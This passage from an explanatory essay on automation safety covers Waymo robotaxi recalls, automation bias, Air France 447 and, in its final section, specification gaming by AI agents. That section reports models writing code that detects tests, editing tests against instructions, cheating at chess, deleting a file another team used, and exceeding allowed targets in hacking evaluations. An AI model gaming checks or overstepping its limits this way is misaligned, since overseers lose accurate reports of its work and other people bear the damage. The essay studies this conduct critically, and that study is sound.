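Waymo said in its filing that no collisions had resulted and that it knew of 12 citations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations. In one, according to a letter in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. The district wrote that Waymo's updates were clearly not working. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Texas authorities had asked the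 company to suspend service in school districts, but it refused because it thought its latest fixes were sufficient.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 of the cars, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. The fix may still have made incidents less frequent. Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the completion of the fix, and another 51 before the query. If there were 100 incidents and 60 came after the fix, for example, the average rate would have fallen from five a week to about 1.2. Bot Mutiny (2026), a blog, notes that the total number of incidents is hidden in the public document, and that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March.

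One of Waymo's cars also struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The authorities are investigating that collision separately.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's designers had planned for dark traffic lights. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that by Waymo's count they handled 7,000 of them successfully. But a car would occasionally request a confirmation check before crossing.

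Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing drivers to swerve round them. Waymo suspended its service. There are no known injuries.

A check that takes a self-driving car a few seconds at one dark traffic light can hold up whole streets if a power cut across a city means many cars need it at once. Waymo responded, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, by sending its fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars would cross junctions more decisively. Only another large power cut would properly test this change.

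### Closed freeway lanes and a police officer's hand

Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to Waymo's filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

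The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who recalled that his car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. The failure was obvious, as Bainbridge recommended failures should be, but Slade, the only person there to notice it, was not driving. Waymo's filing records no collision or injury in any of these events.

The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo's cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June. According to Rivers, eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake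 police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), the department's spokesman called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that the new incidents came after corrective action over those in May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the company's second halt on California freeways in 2026. Waymo says the incidents involving closed lanes caused no collisions or injuries.

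A collision led to the other November recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at a junction before something temporarily obstructed the officer. It does not mention any injuries. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver who has just seen an officer raise a hand will normally keep waiting if a passing lorry blocks their view. Waymo finished updating its cars two weeks before it filed the recall, so there has been little time to see whether the fix works.

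### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It slowed but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as a fault that can occur on faster roads. Waymo responded by keeping its cars away from more kinds of weather and updating their maps.

The Bay Area's streets flooded on 18 November. Waymo had reduced its fleet beforehand because of the forecast, but one car still stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that the car blocked one of the only passable lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists a second car, disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, and says Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. There are no known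 injuries. Five days later, the company paused the service again, this time before the storms forecast for Thanksgiving week arrived.

It is unclear whether the April measures worked. The car on Oak Street stopped for the water, but that recall concerned faster roads, and the car on Bayshore Boulevard still got into trouble.

Woods's account fits this record fairly well. The cars drove into the closed lanes at speed, rather than getting gradually worse as the road became stranger. The service as a whole declined more gently because people at Waymo supplied the flexibility that the software lacked, taking the cars off the freeways in April, May and November and off the streets before a storm. But several of these failures began in conditions that the designers knew about, so Woods's boundary does not simply separate expected conditions from unexpected ones.

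### How a low crash rate fits with repeated failures

Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers, and they have also failed repeatedly at things most drivers manage. Both can be true because a crash rate is an average over all driving, while the recalls concern a few rare situations. A rare situation adds this much to the average:

added injury crashes per mile = encounters per mile × chance of failing × chance that a failure injures someone

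Suppose a robotaxi encounters a closed lane once every 100,000 miles, drives into one in ten, and injures someone in 1% of those cases. In 100 million miles it would encounter 1,000 closed lanes, enter 100 and cause one injury crash. Waymo's cars have about 67 injury crashes in that distance, so the total would rise to 68. Nobody could detect that increase in the crash statistics, even though the car drives into one in ten closed lanes.

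Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where the closed-lane failures happened, so its published comparison provides little evidence about driving there. Crash rates also leave out failures that don't cause a crash, such as a car blocking a fire engine or driving through a work zone while the crew is away.

Supporters of robotaxis can fairly complain that the list of failures doesn't show how often the cars handled the same situations correctly. Eleven closed-lane incidents would be terrible in 50 encounters but rather good in 50,000. Human drivers make the same mistakes, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they illegally pass school buses before recalling the cars over that problem. The crash rate is the better guide for a city deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but the failures matter more to a road crew deciding whether to rely on cones to keep the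 cars out of a closed lane.

### Why new situations keep arriving

Repeated fixes would eventually solve the problem if there were only a few kinds of unusual situations. Engineers can estimate how far a fleet is from having encountered them all, even without knowing how many there are.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10 million encounters, and its engineers have sorted them into kinds, such as a parked lorry, a loose horse or a sofa in the road. Some kinds have turned up thousands of times, but 500 have turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is:

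chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ all encounters

Here that is 500 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 20,000, so a fleet with 100,000 encounters a day would meet about five new kinds of situation daily.

Of the 10 million records, 500 are each the only one of their kind, so a record picked at random has a 500 in 10 million chance of being unlike all the others. If the next encounter comes from the same sort of driving, its chance of being new should be almost the same, whether the records already cover 2,000 kinds of encounter or 200,000.

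More driving lowers the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind, but often slowly, because new kinds seen only once replace those that turn up a second time. If 600 kinds have appeared exactly once after 20 million encounters, the chance is 3 in 100,000, and the fleet still meets three new kinds a day. A bigger fleet also meets new kinds faster. Claims Journal has reported that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. If the hypothetical fleet grew that much, it would meet 15 new kinds a day.

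The estimate assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, so it will be too low when the fleet moves to a snowier city. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort situations into kinds. If all construction zones count as one kind, Waymo's cars had encountered it long before November. But a closed ramp with warning signs could count as a different kind from a lane marked off by cones, in which case a fix for one may do nothing for the other.

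A new kind of situation also doesn't necessarily cause a failure. A car that brakes for sofas will probably brake the first time it encounters a wardrobe. People who expect general-purpose AI to end brittleness rely on this kind of generalization, and the Good–Turing estimate doesn't prove them wrong. It shows only that a fleet can't count on having already encountered every kind of situation it will have to handle.

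### Restrict, detect, stop and update

Developers of self-driving cars say that even without foreseeing everything, they can keep the cars within tested conditions, detect when those conditions end, stop the car safely, and then correct every car in the fleet.

Restriction works best when the limit is easy to check. A car's map shows which roads are freeways, so Waymo could enforce its freeway halt reliably. A rule against construction zones is much harder to enforce because crews move them every night. The pause before the Thanksgiving storms relied on a weather forecast, which is safer than relying on each car to detect deep water. However, pausing leaves people without the service in bad weather, when they may most want a ride.

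Software that doesn't recognise a construction zone can drive wrongly there and also miss that the car has left its operating envelope. Designers can give the software other signs of trouble to check for, such as unusually slow traffic or a lane that isn't where the map shows it. The June software did something similar by slowing cars that might be in a construction zone, but it did not prevent the autumn incidents.

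A driverless car can stop safely in an empty car park, but not in the middle of a junction or the last dry lane of a flooded street. It should stop only if it is likely to do less harm standing still than carrying on, and judging this requires it to interpret the same situation it has just failed to interpret. It also has to take other cars into account, because traffic can get round one stopped robotaxi, but a power cut or a flood may stop many together and block the road for ambulances. A remote worker who notices in time can help a single car, but may have a long queue when the whole fleet needs help.

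The developers' strongest point is that they can correct every car. Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus fix on every affected car, and 13 days to install the June freeway software. But the school-bus fault first appeared after an update. To be sure a release is an improvement, a company has to check that it handles both the situation it was written to fix and those that earlier releases handled.

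### What would settle the question

Robotaxi companies could publish how often their cars meet situations such as closed lanes, stopped school buses, traffic lights that are out and flooded roads. They could also report how often the cars handle each one correctly, slow down, ask for help, stop somewhere safe, stop somewhere dangerous, or carry on at speed. Mostly safe stops would support the developers, but if the cars mostly drove on at speed until something went wrong, Woods's description would be more accurate.

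They could also publish the number of new kinds of failure per million miles for each software release. Outsiders should define the kinds in advance, because a company could otherwise hide a new kind of failure by classifying it as an old one. A steady fall in that rate, including in new cities and bad weather, would be good evidence that the systems are becoming less brittle. If new kinds of failure kept appearing at about the same rate after each fix, that would support Woods's complaint about a little more technology.

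Testers could find out whether the decline is gradual or sudden by closing a lane on a private track and making the closure harder to recognise, either by removing one cone at a time or by covering the signs. A system that declines gradually would slow down or request help more often as the cones disappeared, while a brittle one would handle the closure correctly until some cone was missing and then drive in at full speed.

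The tests would have to be long, because a car that fails at one closed lane in 1,000 can easily pass the first few hundred. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a car would have to handle about 3,000 varied closures without a failure. The count should start again after a major software update.

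## Whether people can catch what the automation gets wrong

When a machine can't stop safely by itself, its designers usually count on a human supervisor. In Jackson's formula, they add a statement to E, the facts about the environment: if the machine goes wrong, somebody will notice in time and correct the problem. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds was one such statement. Bainbridge argued that these statements are often false, and psychologists have been testing parts of them since the 1940s.

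### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for small blips from German submarines. *Workload Transition* explains that these observers were well trained and obviously wanted to succeed, but missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his "Clock Test", people watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second for up to two hours. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. After about half an hour, they were catching 10 to 15% fewer of the jumps.

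Mackworth's results suggest that attention to a monotonous display declines even when people have nothing else to do. Most supervisors have other tasks, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that this matters a great deal. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

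After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently in both conditions. Fatigue alone can't explain this difference. A likelier explanation is that people look where they expect looking to be useful. If the routine behaves the same way for 20 minutes, a busy person learns to watch the fuel instead, which is reasonable as long as the routine misses nothing.

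A dedicated watcher on a short shift may therefore do much better than a pilot who has other tasks. Experience helps less. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Trusting the aid's silence and its instructions

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It can cause *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the system despite contradictory information.

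Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without a computerised aid on a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

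Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the instructions were wrong. Overconfidence in the aid doesn't seem to explain these errors, since students estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. But students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

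Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) wrote that the disparity between the groups should "set off alarm bells". However, the students with the aid did better overall. These are the average numbers of correct responses:

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, participants gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. If each of those six errors did twice as much harm as an ordinary one, the aid would have done slightly more harm than good. The experiment is good evidence that automation creates new errors, but whether it helps overall depends on how serious those errors are.

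These were students with little at stake. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a similar way, and the pilots made both kinds of error too. Some pilots also remembered seeing signs of a problem that their displays had never shown.

### Doctors who get used to AI

Radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when a computer gives them a wrong suggestion. Programmers also struggle to judge code, as the TiCoder experiment showed.

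People who work with AI may also get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

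The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

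This part of the research was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detection were 31% lower. They could not rule out a heavier workload as a factor. In Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Doctors may find less when they are hurried, whether or not they have used AI. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

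Even if AI did cause the decline, it might still be worth using. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI added that much to the earlier rate of 28.4%, doctors would find adenomas in 36.5% of patients with AI and 22.4% without. Overall detection would improve if they used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. But if doctors in those trials had already become used to AI, their unaided detection may already have fallen, and the trials would overstate the gain.

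The Polish figures also don't measure how often doctors catch what the AI misses while it is on, which is a supervisor's main job. They do suggest that a hospital shouldn't expect its old detection rate when the AI is out of order.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, reconstructs what happened. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Shortly after 2:10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft's computers received conflicting speeds, and the autopilot switched off, followed within seconds by the automatic thrust control.

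The co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, in cloud and some turbulence, close to the greatest height the aircraft could sustain. An A330's computers normally stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, meaning the wings no longer produce enough lift. Without reliable speed readings, the computers turned that protection off. The cockpit screen listed several consequences of the fault, but no message clearly stated that the measured speeds did not match.

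The aircraft began to roll to the right. The co-pilot flying overcorrected and pulled the nose up sharply. BEA's simulation indicates that without his inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed height. Instead it climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. His colleague noticed within about eleven seconds that they had lost the speed readings, and then told him several times to descend. Neither called for the emergency procedure, which gives a nose angle and engine power that pilots can safely use without knowing their speed.

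The speed display on the left side of the cockpit was wrong for only 29 seconds. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot switched off, and within a minute the aircraft had left the range in which it could fly normally. The pilot selected full power but kept pulling the nose up. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

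Both co-pilots had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. But that exercise produced none of the warning messages that filled the screen that night. Neither pilot had trained for the procedure, or for flying by hand, at high altitude. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, where they knew a warning was coming. BEA thinks the shock made their difficulties worse.

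The stall warning was misleading. By design, whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers ignored the sensors that triggered the warning, so it fell silent in the deepest part of a stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped.

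The BEA's job is to improve safety, not to assign blame. A French court acquitted Airbus in 2023, but in May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court found them "solely and entirely responsible". Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) notes that the prosecutors had argued against a conviction. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

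### Thirteen crews who coped

BEA also studied 13 other flights on which an A330 or its sister aircraft, the A340, lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot switched itself off every time. Four of the crews did not recognise the problem, and BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews applied the procedure. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. The pilots mostly held the aircraft steady or descended a little until the readings came back.

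These flights are good evidence that people do rescue automated systems, but they are not a fair sample, because BEA could study only cases with enough data. Even in a fair sample, 13 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in five. The rescues also kept anyone from noticing that crews weren't using the prescribed procedure. BEA found that Air France, Airbus and the authorities considered the risk under control because the procedure existed and none of the known flights had strayed far from its path.

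People seem to handle an automated system's mistakes best when they have time and a separate source of information. The officers who doubted the missile warning from Thule knew that Khrushchev was in New York, and Amazon's engineers had hours to try different remedies. The co-pilots of flight 447 had less than a minute, and the instruments they needed for checking had failed.

### Why rare failures are harder to catch

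Suppose a pharmacy robot packs medicines and a pharmacist checks every packet. As the robot improves, she sees fewer mistakes, expects fewer, and catches a smaller share:

| Robot | Mistakes per year | Share she catches | Mistakes that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| Somewhat better | 500 | 75% | 125 |
| Much better | 100 | 60% | 40 |

The number of mistakes that reach patients is:

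mistakes that reach patients = robot's mistakes × (1 − share caught)

The somewhat better robot makes half as many mistakes, but the share the pharmacist misses rises from 10% to 25%, so more mistakes reach patients. The much better robot makes a tenth as many mistakes, and although the share she misses quadruples, fewer reach patients.

A large enough gain in a robot's reliability outweighs any loss of vigilance in the person checking its work. If she used to miss 10% of its mistakes, and it now makes fewer than a tenth as many, fewer will get through even if she stops checking altogether. A modest gain may not make up for her lapses.

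This assumes that every mistake does equal harm. If the engineers fix the common mistakes first, the ones that remain may be stranger and more dangerous. If each of the much better robot's 40 mistakes did three times as much harm as one of the old robot's, together they would do as much harm as 120 of the old ones, and patients would be worse off.

The experiments don't show how quickly the share of errors people catch falls in real work. The automated aid in Skitka's experiment made 12 mistakes in little more than an hour, whereas a pilot may go a whole career without losing all the airspeed readings. Real supervisors may therefore be less alert than her student participants, although they have more training and far more to lose.

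### Training, displays, alarms and safe stops

Skitka tested three possible remedies on 144 students. Some worked in pairs rather than alone, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The training also varied, teaching some students that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some that people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids.

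Only the training about these errors made a measurable difference. Students who received it followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students who learned only that they could check. The training did not reduce omission errors. Adding a second person reduced neither kind of error, but Skitka also gave that person 75 multiplication problems to do, so the experiment is weak evidence about a colleague whose only job is to watch. Mosier and colleagues likewise found that making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly help. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

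Training someone to question an instruction is easier than training them to notice that one is missing, because an instruction gives them a moment at which to check. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that people who see all such errors as "over-reliance" tend to favour training and new procedures, which don't address every cause.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing, which suggests another remedy. Without making the machine less reliable, a pharmacy could slip harmless test mistakes in among the real packets and tell the pharmacist afterwards. The tests would give her mistakes to find and would measure how many she catches. Airport X-ray scanners similarly add images of weapons to scans of real bags.

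Regular practice without the automation may not be enough to prevent loss of skill. The Polish doctors performed almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate without it still fell. If AI caused the decline, working without it that often did not prevent it. Practice may have to include difficult situations. BEA, for example, recommended regular exercises in approaching and recovering from a stall, including at high altitude.

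BEA also recommended that regulators consider requiring a display of the angle at which the air meets the wings, so that pilots could see a stall coming. This seems sensible, but BEA based the recommendation on reconstructions of accidents and incidents and did not measure how many more crews would recover with the display.

Alarms help only if people believe them. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning on the earlier flights thought it was irrelevant. People have even more reason to doubt an alarm when the fault it detects is rare. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, and an alarm nearly always detects it but also sounds falsely in 1% of hours. In 10,000 hours there will be about 100 false alarms and one real one, so a supervisor who ignores the alarm will be right about 99% of the time. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false ones about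 a hundredfold.

An automatic safe stop removes the need for a quick human response. It suits a packing robot, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a robotaxi that stops to call for remote help may block a junction. Where stopping is impossible, the automation could keep the system steady while people work out what is wrong. BEA's simulation suggests this might have helped on flight 447, since the aircraft would have kept roughly its height without the pilot's inputs. Someone or something would still have had to keep the wings level.

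### What would settle the question

The most useful figure would be:

share caught = failures the supervisor corrected in time ÷ all failures that needed correcting

It is hard to measure how often people catch automation failures because it is hard to count all the failures. Supervisors can't report failures they never noticed, so their counts will overstate how often they catch them. Accident investigators mostly see cases in which nobody corrected the problem in time, so counts based on accidents will understate it. Mosier's pilots showed that memory can't make up for the missing counts either.

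Someone other than the person checking the automation therefore has to look for its failures. Airlines could search the recorded data from every flight for speed readings that disagree, whether or not the crew reported anything. Hospitals could record colonoscopies and have other doctors, who don't know what the AI marked, look for growths it missed. A pharmacy could audit a random sample of packets before the pharmacist checks them. If the audit found 30 mistakes and she then caught 10 of them, her catch rate would be about a third, even if she had caught hundreds of mistakes that year and felt sure she missed very few.

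Researchers could test the effect of rarity directly by randomly assigning working supervisors to systems with planted failures in one item out of 10, 100 or 1,000. The rarest condition would take a long time, because 100 failures would require 100,000 items. If the share caught stayed high in that condition, designers could reasonably rely on a supervisor to catch what the specification missed. If the share fell nearly in proportion to the failure rate, much of the benefit of a more reliable machine would disappear, and designers would do better to plan as if there were no supervisor.

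## Whether more capable AI follows the intention or exploits the wording

If supervisors miss much of what goes wrong, the results depend heavily on whether the machine itself works towards what people meant. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index show that AI agents now more often produce work a client would accept, but not what an agent does when it can't do the job and could make it look finished instead.

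*Specification gaming* happens when a learning system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Researchers also call it reward hacking or cheating. In 2016, for example, an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon collecting points without finishing the race.

### How training on a score produces it

In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, and an automatic check scores each attempt. The training then makes whatever behavior led to high scores more likely, whether or not the designers would approve of it.

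Suppose a model is learning to repair software, and its honest repairs pass the tests 30% of the time. In 1% of its attempts, it instead writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, which passes 90% of the time. If training favours the two approaches in proportion to their pass rates, the ratio of these shortcuts to honest repairs triples every round. The shortcuts make up 71% of attempts after five rounds and more than 99% after ten.

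If honest repairs also passed 90% of the time, the shortcut would have no advantage and would stay at 1%. A more capable model therefore needs shortcuts less often, but it can also find more of them, and people tend to give it harder tasks on which honest work still fails.

### The mathematics of a proxy

Passing the tests is a proxy for working software, much as the light at Three Mile Island was a proxy for a closed valve. Nobody at Three Mile Island was searching for ways to make the light wrong, however, while training rewards any way of passing the tests. A simple model shows what happens when people select strongly on a proxy:

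proxy = value + error

If value and error are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean zero, the average value of the items with proxy score p is:

expected value = p × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

When quality and error contribute equally to the variance of a score, half of the apparent gain from choosing the highest score is real, on average. For example, a publisher might receive 1,000 novels and print the one her reader scores highest, where the scores depend equally on the quality of the book and the reader's mood. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the winning novel will have an average score of about 4.6 and an average quality of about 2.3. With a million novels, the figures are 6.9 and 3.4. The winning novel is on average worse than its score suggests, but choosing from more novels still tends to get the publisher a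 better book.

This changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal curve. Suppose the reader scores every novel accurately, except that one author in a thousand bribes him to add 100 points. With ten novels, there is probably no bribe, and the winner's quality averages about 1.5. With 10,000 novels, about ten authors have bribed him, and the best of their novels wins. Its quality still averages about 1.5, so the publisher gains nothing from searching a thousand times as many novels, even though the best of the 10,000 is about 3.9.

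The difference comes from the most likely way to reach an extreme score. If value and error follow the same normal distribution, a score of 10 most likely combines a value of 5 with an error of 5, because two fairly large deviations are more likely than one very large one. If instead value stays normal but the probability of a large error e falls only as 1/e⁴, a value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as an even split. As the score rises further in this second case, the expected value falls back towards that of an item picked at random.

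Automatic checks can easily have errors of this kind, since a single flaw may give a worthless program full marks. A check that correctly judges 999 of 1,000 ordinary attempts can therefore still be a bad target for training. But the formula assumes that the errors don't change, and developers can repair a flaw once they find it.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of 20 models on 25 scenarios. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that cheating here covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent assigned to free up space in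 shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
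| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models could be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to either GPT-6.2 Sol's or Gemini 4 Neon's. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the table. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

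### Tests that contradict the task

It is often hard to tell whether an agent cheated or found a clever solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It takes programming tasks from existing collections and changes the tests to contradict the written description. If the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, for instance, the altered tests might require it to report that 7 is not prime. A correct program would fail these tests, so any program that passes must have departed from the description, perhaps by treating 7 as a special case.

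Each task had two versions. One changed a single expected answer in the tests, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

Under these instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the larger repair jobs with one altered answer and on 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one altered answer. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction, while others left the tests unchanged and wrote code that behaved differently when it detected a test.

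A drawback of the design is that people seldom set impossible tasks on purpose. They do set them by accident, and an agent that cheats then hides the mistake from the person who could correct it. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a way to find contradictions between a task and its tests before the agent starts. One AI agent writes a specification from the task description and the existing code, without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests into the formal language Lean. Like claimcheck, the system keeps the two readings separate so that one can't influence the other. A third agent connects them, and Lean checks whether a program that follows the specification would have to fail a test.

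For the function above, the specification would give "prime" for 7 and the test would require "not prime", so Lean could prove the conflict by calculation. But if the first agent misunderstands the description, it may reject a correct test.

Tests can also match the description but cover only part of it. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that if a coding agent can run its checker while it works, a passing score doesn't mean the agent built what people asked for.

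### Do more capable models cheat more?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on the larger tasks. But Anthropic's newer models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's showed less improvement. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o1-preview tried to cheat in 36% of its games and the later o3 in 88%. However, OpenAI's newest models now have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's table.

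The tests differ too much to combine these numbers into a single trend. In Gray Swan's results, Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5, and the newer Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the Gemini models also differ in size.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether more capable models break the rules more or less often in its tests of hacking skills, which limit the systems a model may attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to go beyond those limits at least sometimes, and that the rate neither rose nor fell clearly with capability. AISI thinks that how developers train a model matters a great deal, as well as how capable it is. Its figures are lower bounds because the automatic monitor it used to count attempts may miss some.

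The best answer at present is probably that whether a model exploits the wording depends more on its developer's training than on its capability. But even if stronger models cheated no more often than weaker ones, they could do more harm. A weak model that cheats at a spreadsheet may leave a wrong total, while a stronger one with access to a company's payment system could do much more damage. AISI also expects stronger models to find cheats that are harder to detect.

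### Unintended actions on real websites

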